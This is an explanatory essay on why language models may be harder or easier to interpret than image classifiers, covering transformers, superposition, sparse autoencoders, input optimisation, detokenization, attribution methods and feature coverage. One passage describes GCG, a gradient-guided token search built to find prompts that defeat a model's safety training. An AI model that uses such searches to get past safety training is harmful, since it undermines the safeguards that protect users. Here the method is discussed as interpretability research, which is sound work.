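# Properties of language modelling argued to make interpretation distinctively hard

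## What interpreting a language model involves and what would make it distinctively hard

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Engineers write the training procedure, and training sets the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine what it computes. Nobody designs the resulting computation, and in most cases nobody understands it. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical test for success, which is whether people can use their understanding of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

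Researchers developed many interpretability methods on image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "beagle" to a photograph. Various authors have since argued that particular properties of language models make those methods fail or work less well. Judging these arguments requires some understanding of what happens inside a language model and what an explanation of it would look like.

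### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step. To process the text "The capital of France is", software first splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each of these five words can be one token, while rarer words are split into several. Every token in the vocabulary has its own learned vector, called its embedding, so the text becomes a sequence of five vectors.

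From then on the model keeps one running vector at each token position, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel, since it does no processing and the layers exchange information through it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block.

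An attention block holds several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at position i with the key at each position j up to and including i, and turns the products into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d )

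Here d is the length of the key vectors. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Suppose that at "is" a head's scores are 3 for "France" and 0 for each of the other four tokens. Since e³ is about 20.1, "France" gets a weight of 20.1/24.1, or 0.83, and the others get about 0.04 each. The head sums the values in these proportions, multiplies the sum by another learned matrix and adds the result to the stream at "is". In this invented example, the head has mostly copied something about France to the position where the model predicts the next word. Despite their name, attention weights are activations, since they vary with the text while the learned matrices stay the same.

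The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It computes g(xW₁)W₂, where x is the vector in the stream, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and g is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of g are the activations of the block's neurons. Each neuron responds to a fixed pattern in the stream, given by a column of W₁, and adds a fixed vector, given by a row of W₂, to the stream in proportion to its activation.

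After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities, perhaps 0.9 for "Paris". This completes one forward pass. The software samples a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, now on six tokens. An answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes, all with the same weights.

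### The image classifier that set the standard

The best-known success of the earlier work was with InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. Each layer slides small grids of learned weights across the image, and those weights are the same for every picture. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that such networks consist of features, that weights join the features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in other networks.

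Their most thorough example is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to curves at one orientation. Olah and colleagues tested this interpretation in seven ways. They synthesised images to activate the neurons as strongly as possible, and got curves. They collected the photographs that produced the strongest responses, drew artificial curves, and rotated images until one detector stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation started. They also examined the 5×5 grid of weights that connects a cruder curve detector in an earlier layer to the later one, and found that the positive weights lie along a curve. The features in later layers that use the detectors also involve curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set weights by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and the handmade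 detectors behaved much like the originals.

They also found larger structures. One circuit for dog heads runs across four layers and has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other before they merge. In another, a neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom.

Olah and colleagues say that this detailed work "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model, and they call their evidence about other networks anecdotal. They also found neurons that respond to several different things, which researchers call polysemantic. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make circuits harder to interpret, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. Anyone who says that language models are harder to interpret than image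 models is therefore comparing them with models that researchers have only partly interpreted.

### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network into simpler parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. If validation fails, researchers revise the descriptions or decompose the network differently.

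In InceptionV1, a single neuron was often a good enough unit to interpret. Neurons seem to be poor units in large language models, where those with one clean meaning appear to be rare, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Attention heads can also be polysemantic, and whole layers are too coarse. Most researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of the numbers in an activation. In a classic example from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Ferrando and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of a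 feature, and that at least one researcher wants the word to cover properties that no human could interpret.

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors demonstrated this in a small network that has to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features are active most of the time, the trained network keeps the two most important and drops the other three. When each feature is active only rarely, the network stores more than two, along directions that overlap. An active feature then makes its neighbours look slightly active too, but rare features are seldom active at the same time, and the ReLU at the output removes small amounts of noise. It is still a hypothesis that large models work this way.

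The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo superposition. Researchers record many activations and train a second network to rewrite each activation h as a sum:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The dᵢ are directions from a learned dictionary, which has more entries than h has dimensions. Each zᵢ is zero or positive and gives the strength of dᵢ in this activation. Training penalises both the squared reconstruction error and the total of the zᵢ, and the second penalty drives most zᵢ to zero. In an invented example, the activation at "France" might be 4 times a "country" direction plus 2 times a "Europe" direction, with every other zᵢ at zero. The SAE provides only numbered directions and an approximate sum, so a person has to work out what each direction represents and supply labels such as "country" and "Europe".

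The simplest way to describe a part is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. Attribution methods estimate how much each input token contributed to the output. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream partway through the network to show which tokens the model would output if the remaining layers did nothing. All of these methods can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an earlier language model, in which human annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

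Some researchers start from a concept and search for the part of the model that encodes it. They use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. To find sentiment, for example, they run the model on positive and negative sentences, record the activations, train a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and test it on new sentences. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about sentiment, but a probe alone cannot show whether the model uses it.

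To test whether an activation affects a model's output, researchers intervene on it. In an interchange intervention, they run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and save one activation. They then run it on "The capital of France is" and replace the corresponding activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", the activation matters for the difference between the two prompts. The test doesn't show whether the activation matters for what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. Testing that requires a different pair of prompts. Researchers also use interventions to check probes. Ferrando and colleagues report work in which researchers subtracted a multiple of a sentiment direction from the residual stream, and the model then generated text of the opposite sentiment.

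### Sorting the claims

Each of these methods rests on assumptions, for instance that the parts have stable meanings or that one forward pass contains the computation of interest. Three questions help to establish what a supposed difficulty amounts to:

1. Does the property belong to language modelling, or do other networks have it as well?
2. Which assumption of an existing method does it break?
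3. Does a method that drops the assumption remove the difficulty?

Superposition also occurs in image models, although it may be more severe in language models. Olah and colleagues described it in the image classifier InceptionV1, which has a clean car detector in one layer. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found polysemantic ones. Superposition breaks the assumption that each neuron has one meaning. SAEs don't make that assumption, and they remove part of the difficulty.

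Architecture needs the same scrutiny. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that many details of the transformer forced them to work quite differently than in the InceptionV1 project. One is the narrowness of the residual stream. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to one. Elhage and colleagues expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret. But this bottleneck is not specific to language, because the same ratio holds in a vision transformer of the same proportions, which takes in an image as a sequence of small patches. Training also has an effect. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that people could interpret some of six vision transformers more easily than others, and that the training objective mattered while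 performance on tasks did not.

Few authors say that language models differ in kind from all other networks. Most point to one specific obstacle. *GraphGhost* (2025) objects that existing methods explain one token at a time, whereas reasoning emerges over successive tokens. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) discusses several obstacles, including that networks need not use human concepts. But it presents them as problems for all interpretability methods, and its example is AlphaZero, a program that plays board games.

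Other authors see an advantage in language. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that vision models can be substantially harder to interpret, because images are continuous signals with entangled meanings while text arrives in discrete tokens. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, welcome a language model's ability to explain in words, but warn that it may hallucinate its explanations. Because opinion is divided, each argument should be attributed only to the people who make it. For example, a researcher who shows that token-by-token explanations miss a line of reasoning has not claimed that language models contain too many concepts to list.

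Five properties of language models recur in these arguments. Text is said to lack natural units comparable to pixels. The range of concepts is open-ended, whereas an image classifier has a fixed list of labels. A prompt can change how the model performs a task without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. The model must also bind attributes to entities as it reads, because "Ann has the key and Bo has the map" contains the same words as "Bo has the key and Ann has the map" but describes a different situation. Finally, a model can spread its reasoning over many generated tokens, so that no single forward pass contains all of it.

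## Tokens and pixels as units of explanation

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. InceptionV1, for example, takes 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Any of these numbers can change slightly and the input will still be a picture. Two well-known methods for explaining image classifiers rely on this. Feature visualisation builds a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron, and attribution methods produce a heat map of the parts of a picture that mattered for the output. A language model receives a sequence of discrete tokens, which can't be changed slightly in the same way, so both methods need changes before they work on text.

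### Building an input by small steps

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from an image of random noise and compute how the activation of one neuron would change if each number in the image rose a little. These derivatives together form the gradient. They then move the whole image a small step in the direction of the gradient and repeat the procedure many times:

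x ← x + η ∇a(x)

Here x is the image, a(x) is the neuron's activation and η is the step size. This is gradient ascent, and its main advantage over collecting photographs is that it separates what activates a neuron from what merely tends to appear alongside it. One neuron produced a picture with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several pictures at once, rewarding differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur, which suggested that the neuron detects that texture instead. Photographs from the dataset supported this interpretation, including one of a spoon whose surface resembled dog fur.

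Gradient ascent on its own mostly gives noise. Fine-grained patterns fill the picture, and the network responds strongly to them although nothing like them occurs in photographs. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels helps, and so does shifting or rotating the image slightly before each step. Some researchers restrict the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell what came from the classifier and what from the generator.

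*What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) explains why optimizing an input to maximize an activation does not carry over from images to text. A pixel can change gradually from green to red, but the word "green" cannot change gradually into the word "red". Gradient ascent can change token embeddings because they are continuous vectors. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has only 50,000 embeddings in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so one step from the embedding of "green" lands on a vector that belongs to no token. Replacing that vector with the nearest token's embedding can lower the activation again.

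Trying every sequence is also impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, sequences of length ten. But the size of the search space cannot be the whole difficulty, because the space of images is far larger. Pixels usually have 256 levels per colour, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels can take about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰ forms. Searching over images is manageable because the gradient is a good guide over short distances and images allow short steps.

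One workaround lets the input be a blend of tokens during the search. The software gives every token j a score sⱼ and feeds the model the vector

x = Σⱼ wⱼEⱼ, with w = softmax(s / T)

where Eⱼ is the embedding of token j and T is a temperature. At a high temperature the blend draws on many tokens. As T falls, the weights concentrate on one token, so the search should end on real text. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, used a version of this called the Gumbel-softmax on an earlier and smaller model, and found short phrases that activated its neurons more strongly than a simple search through a corpus did.

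The results on BERT were unpredictable. In one of Bäuerle and Wexler's runs, the search could change only a single word. They tested the whole vocabulary at that position and found "hands" activated the neuron most. The search had given "hands" a very low weight while it was still blending tokens, and it ended with a choice between fragments such as "##pile" and "##gas", none of which activated the neuron much. In another example, a neuron responded strongly to "for" but far less to the tokens with the closest embeddings. Gradient ascent needs the activation to rise gradually toward the best input, and here it did not. The same procedure was better at reconstructing sentences from all the activations of an early layer, where it could recover most of the original sentence.

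### Searching among real tokens

Later methods stay with real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. If g is the gradient at one position, then replacing the current token with token j changes the activation by roughly

Δa ≈ g · (Eⱼ − E_current)

A single backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every token at every position. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used it in an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for prompts that defeat a model's safety training. GCG picks replacements at random from the tokens with the best estimates, runs the model on each new prompt and keeps the best one. The estimate assumes that the activation changes linearly between two embeddings, which is reasonable for a slight change in a pixel but doubtful when one token replaces another.

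Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted GCG to feature visualisation. GCG tends to produce gibberish, so they added a penalty for improbable text:

L(t) = a(t) − λC(t)

C(t) is the average of −log p over the tokens of the prompt t, where p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maintains eight prompts at once, each with its own λ. A run therefore ends with a range of prompts, from readable ones with moderate activations to gibberish with high activations. A run took about 200 seconds on Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model.

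One neuron in layer 10 responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". EPO found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and even more strongly to combinations such as "ie for example", which a search through existing text would be unlikely to find. The outcome depended heavily on the random starting prompt. Over 60 runs on this neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Two-token words were a particular obstacle, because replacing either token alone spoils the word and the search never gets to replace both. A scan of 100 million tokens of existing text did slightly better than EPO when the target was a random direction in the residual stream and the prompts had to be about as fluent as ordinary writing.

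Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have since given researchers cleaner targets than neurons. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tested several search methods on 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, counting only prompts whose C(t) fell in the range typical of human writing. For 95% of the features, EPO found a prompt that activated the feature more strongly than the best corpus example did. The search sometimes corrected an existing interpretation. For example, Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, had a misleading description of one feature, and EPO's prompts showed that the feature responds mostly to the number "1".

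In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) compared the methods on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, scoring prompts by activation alone, regardless of fluency. GCG beat EPO on 63% of the features, while in ContextBench EPO had beaten GCG on 92%. The difference in scoring explains part of the disagreement, since GCG's prompts are rarely fluent enough to count in ContextBench. Cardoso and colleagues also ran GCG on six independent prompts, whereas EPO's prompts tend to become variations of a single one. Their own method builds prompts token by token from likely continuations, keeping several groups separate so that they don't all converge on the same text, and then replaces tokens much as GCG does. It beat GCG on 70% of the features and EPO on 79%.

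They also checked how much the gradient helps. The replacements that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. Runs of GCG from the same starting prompt ended with very different activations, with a median spread of 0.20 times the highest activation in the dataset.

Images optimised to activate a feature are poor unless they are constrained to resemble natural images. Cardoso and colleagues found no equivalent benefit for text. Penalising improbable prompts lowered activations and did not make the prompts easier to interpret. Three raters scored prompts for 60 features, and for GCG the scores rose with activation (correlation 0.645). The raters had already seen a description of each feature and its strongest examples from the dataset, so they were judging how well a prompt matched a known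 pattern, which is easier than discovering the pattern from the prompt.

Feature visualisation works on text, but it is slow and its results vary from run to run. Researchers can often do without it by searching a large corpus for the passages that activate a feature most. The lack of small steps between tokens affects only the input. Activations inside a language model are as continuous as those inside an image classifier, so probes, SAEs and interchange interventions avoid the problem.

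### How early layers reassemble words

A second drawback of tokens as units of explanation is that many of them mean nothing. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a corpus until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. The resulting pieces can cut across the meaningful parts of a word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, give the example of "unhappiness", which may become "un", "h" and "appiness". Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, argue that such tokens are suboptimal building blocks for meaning and that tokenisers should take linguistic structure into account, though they present many of their broader claims as conjectures.

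There is good evidence that a model's early layers put these fragments back together into words. Researchers call this detokenization, a term that Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, trace to a 2022 paper by Elhage and co-authors. If the model computed with fragments all the way through, explanations of it would be hard to read.

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 7B, a model with 32 layers, combines the tokens of a word into a representation of the whole word. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens. A simple classifier distinguished the two groups from the activation at the last token with 89% accuracy at layer 13. At the second-to-last token, where the word is not yet complete, its accuracy was only 61%. The researchers also split words that normally have their own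 token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". By layer 15, the activation at the last token was closest to the embedding of the original word in more than 80% of cases.

Words without a token of their own need a different test, because there is no embedding to compare them with. The researchers took the activation at each word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt that told the model to repeat a word. The model reproduced the whole word in 64% of cases when the activation came from the best layers. It succeeded from at least one layer for 77% of the words. The model may have no unified representation of the other 23%, or it may have one that this test cannot detect.

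Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out which components reassemble split words. They split single-token words in two and measured the similarity between the late-layer activation at the last piece and the activation for the unsplit word. For "po" + "or" the similarity was 0.91, so the model recovered "poor". For "err" + "or" it was only 0.48. Both splits end in the same token, so any difference must come from the first piece. In an interchange intervention, they then copied the output of one attention block in the model's second layer from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Across 6,409 such pairs, the copied output moved the late activation 53% of the way towards the other word. The effect was about an eighth as large with ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", where there is no word to reassemble.

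The next test used pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder", which works, and "fo" + "od", which does not. Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the MLP block in the same layer closed 53%. So attention carries information about the earlier piece to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. Attention and the MLP played the same roles in twelve models from eight families, within roughly the first 6 to 30% of the layers.

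A failure at this stage affects the output. After "ad" + "vanced" the model predicted continuations such as "technology". After "advance" + "d" it predicted "raft" and "iet", evidently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word such as "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter can predict such failures from the early activations with a simple probe (an AUROC of 0.97 on natural text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their method compares the split word with its unsplit form, so their evidence covers only English words that also exist as a single token. It cannot test words that the tokeniser always splits, which are the ones that matter in practice. Kaplan and colleagues' results are less complete but are a better guide to those words.

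A fairly simple way to study what a model represents about a word is to look at the activation at the word's last token, a few layers in. A single neuron will usually not be enough, though. Baeumel and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* that individual neurons in BERT do not represent clear-cut units such as words.

### Dividing credit among tokens

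Heat maps raise a different problem. For an image classifier, the simplest heat map shows the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. A derivative only measures the effect of a tiny change, however, and it can be close to zero for something that clearly matters, for example when the classifier is already so certain that a slightly clearer picture makes no difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy in 2017, called integrated gradients. It adds up the derivatives along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

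IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The inputs' shares add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the method explains why the score differs from the baseline score.

For images, the usual baseline is a black image, and the path runs through brighter and brighter versions of the photograph. But a pixel that is black in the photograph gets no credit, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if black fur is what identifies the animal.

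Text has no obvious counterpart to the black image used as a baseline for pixels. One option is a vector of zeros, which is not the embedding of any token. Every point between it and the real text matches no token either, so the method evaluates the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Another option is a special token that stands for padding or a hidden word, but some models were never trained to process such a token in the middle of a sentence. Each token also enters a language model as hundreds or thousands of numbers, and researchers have to combine the scores for those numbers into one score per token.

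The choice of baseline affects how much of a model's output is attributed to a word. Suppose a model rates the sentence "The film was not bad" as mildly positive. Replacing "bad" with "good" lowers the rating, so "bad" gets a positive share. Replacing it with "boring" hardly changes the rating, so the share is close to zero. Both results are correct, but they measure the effect of "bad" relative to different words.

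Thompson and colleagues avoid the empty token. At every position in a prompt, they try 32 real replacement tokens and record how far a neuron's activation falls with the most damaging replacement and with the least damaging one. They found that a neuron in layer 2 depended on the last few tokens of its prompt, while one in layer 17 depended on earlier context. This method keeps every input within real text, but the result still depends on which replacements the researchers try.

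Shapley values, another common way to divide credit, come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. For text, the tokens are the players, and the payoff v(S) is the model's score when only the tokens in S are present. A token's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score when it joins the tokens already there, averaged over every order in which the tokens could arrive.

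Take "not bad", with invented sentiment scores of 0 for the empty text, −1 for "not" alone, −3 for "bad" alone and +1 for both together:

| Order | "not" adds | "bad" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not" arrives first | −1 − 0 = −1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| "bad" arrives first | 1 − (−3) = 4 | −3 − 0 = −3 |
| Average | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The shares add up to 1, as they should. But they conceal how the phrase works. The two words alone add up to −4, and together they score +1, so the combination is worth

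v(not bad) − v(not) − v(bad) + v(empty) = 1 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 5

The Shapley value gives half of this interaction to each word, which raises "not" from −1 to 1.5 and "bad" from −3 to −0.5. A second model that cannot handle negation, and just scores "not" as 1.5 and "bad" as −0.5 and adds them, has the same Shapley values. A heat map of these values would therefore look identical for a model that reverses the meaning of "bad" and for one that adds up word scores.

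Researchers can report the interaction alongside the shares. This takes much more work in a longer text, because 20 tokens have 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. Researchers can also treat "not bad" as one unit with a share of +1, which makes the explanation shorter but doesn't explain the negation inside the unit. Image models have the same problem. The car detector in InceptionV1 needs windows above wheels, and a heat map that credits the two areas separately leaves out that arrangement.

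### Words, sentences and passages

Grouping tokens hides some relations and makes others visible, so the size of the group needs justifying. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, propose units of roughly a paragraph. They had one model write texts from 669 prompts. They had a second model divide the texts into chunks and label each as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code, and people then checked the labels. They ran Mistral-7B on each chunk, averaged its activations and trained simple classifiers to predict the label.

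The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. On an established collection of web texts, whose eight categories overlap more, the best score was 0.71. In both cases, classifiers did worse on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights, so the trained model represents more about genre than the tokens alone provide.

The model may not compute in such units. An average over a whole paragraph would reveal the genre even if the model represented only small things, such as the brackets in code or the quotation marks in speech. To find out, researchers would have to change the representation of genre and see whether the text that follows changes too. Other researchers analyse long written reasoning sentence by sentence.

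The evidence so far does not favour any one size of unit. A researcher who looks only at words will miss the failure on "advance" + "d", and scores for single tokens do not capture the meaning of "not bad". The sensible unit depends on the behaviour a researcher wants to explain, and the same model may need different units for different behaviours.

### Pixels and patches as a standard of comparison

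A single pixel means nothing on its own, so pixels are not the natural units that text is said to lack. A green value of 140 could belong to a leaf, a car or a traffic light. People can read a heat map over a photograph mostly because they recognise the object under the highlighted area. Most tokens in ordinary English, by contrast, are whole words or recognisable parts of words.

The ease of reading heat maps has also misled people. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the resulting heat maps with the originals. A map that explains what a classifier has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. The maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the higher layers were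 random, and still outlined the object much as a simple edge detector would. Plain gradients and the original Grad-CAM passed the test. So some of the heat maps that made image classifiers seem easy to explain contained little information about the classifier.

Joseph (2024), in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, argues that vision is more ambiguous than language. A vision transformer processes image patches much as a language model processes tokens, but tokens come from a fixed list of about 50,000 entries, and there is no such list of patches. In Joseph's example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

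The logit lens can express a language model's activation as scores for tokens, but images have no comparable list of units. When Joseph tried the same method on a vision transformer, the 1,000 ImageNet classes took the place of a vocabulary, though they are too few to name everything a patch can show. On a photograph of a cat in a toilet, the method worked surprisingly well. Patches showing the cat came out as "cat" and those showing the toilet as "toilet", although the model had only learned to label whole images. In another picture, the centre of a green apple came out as "bagel".

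Engineers also choose the patch size. Smaller patches improve accuracy but require more computation. Halving the side of a patch gives four times as many patches, so attention has to compare sixteen times as many pairs. Engineers similarly choose the size of a tokeniser's vocabulary, but tokens at least follow regularities in the text, whereas the edge of a patch can cut through an object such as an eye.

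Joseph argues from examples and does not measure how ambiguous patches and tokens are. Her point about the dictionary is still a good one for inputs and outputs, and it fits Zhou and colleagues' view that discrete tokens make language models easier to interpret. It is weaker for the activations in between, because the activation at the word "goldfinch" can also represent the bird, its colour or animals in general. The vocabulary identifies the token at that position, but not which of its properties the model represents there.

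## How many concepts a language model represents

The activation at the word "goldfinch" may represent a bird, a colour and other things. An explanation of the model has to identify which, and that requires some idea of what the model can represent. This looks manageable for an ImageNet classifier, which only has to distinguish 1,000 classes. A language model has to predict text about tax law, divorce, Python errors and anything else people write about, so a catalogue of its features may never be complete. Explanations based on an incomplete catalogue will have gaps that are hard to foresee.

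The best-known evidence for this comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models at the time. They thought it quite likely that they were still "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the model's features.

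The contrast with 1,000 labels is too simple, though, because labels are only the classifier's possible answers. InceptionV1 also has features for curves and fur, which are not among its labels, and as with language models, nobody has a complete list of its features.

### Tokens, features and concepts

Confusing a model's vocabulary, its features and the concepts it can handle can make the argument seem stronger than it is. Engineers choose the size of the vocabulary, perhaps 50,000 tokens. Training fixes the number of features, though that number is unknown. Text can express an unlimited number of concepts, because people can always describe something new, such as a tax on second-hand umbrellas.

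Suppose a model has one feature for each of 100 colours and one for each of 100 kinds of object. Those 200 features can represent 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs, such as a green umbrella. With another 100 features for materials, 300 features cover a million combinations. An open range of concepts therefore doesn't imply an open-ended list of features, provided that the model can combine them. (It must also keep track of which colour belongs to which object when a text mentions several.)

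A dictionary with a separate entry for every pair would need 10,000 entries. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) makes the general point that giving each concept its own unit requires at least as many units as concepts. Templeton and colleagues give an example of combining features instead, which requires fewer of them. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

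### What a larger dictionary adds

How far real models economise in this way is an empirical question, which researchers study mainly with SAEs. Each entry in an SAE's dictionary is only an estimate of one of the model's features, although researchers often call the entries features too.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Anthropic has not published the width of the stream. If it has about 12,000 dimensions, as in GPT-3, the largest SAE has some 2,800 entries per dimension, according to the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active at a given token. In the largest SAE, 65% of the entries stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were active.

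Some entries in the larger dictionaries, including a group about earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest. Others were narrower versions of existing entries, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. For example, one "San Francisco" entry in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

To measure coverage, the researchers gave the model phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five dictionary entries most active at the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of what activates each entry, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of any description. The largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many.

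Coverage depended on how often a concept occurs in text. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For a dictionary with N working entries, a concept had an even chance of its own entry when its frequency was roughly

f ≈ 1/N

or slightly less. With 12 million working entries, that is about one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working entries.

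The computation needed to train an SAE grows faster than the size of its dictionary. If learning each concept takes a fixed number of examples, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of entries, N. Computation is proportional to the number of entries multiplied by the amount of data, so it grows with N². Going from 12 million to a billion working entries would take about 7,000 times as much computation. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training the model had, and concluded that researchers need more efficient algorithms.

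These results don't show that the model itself represents rare concepts poorly. The SAEs were trained on text much like the model's own training data, so the same concepts were rare for both. Experiments on artificial data, where the true features are known, suggest that the SAE is at least partly responsible. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recover the common features in such data better than the rare ones. An SAE may also reconstruct a concept that has no entry of its own by combining other entries, as with New York City in the example above.

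### Whether the entries are the right units

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would recover the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit can be broken down further. They tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find such units, using eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

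To test whether a smaller SAE's dictionary was complete, they added single entries to it from a larger SAE. An entry that improves the reconstruction contains something the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it is similar to an existing entry, so the same thing is counted twice. Entries whose direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. When they compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 entries, 657 of the larger one's entries fell below that threshold, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Doubling the dictionary from 768 entries reduced the squared error by 18%, while the last doubling, to 98,304, reduced it by only 6%.

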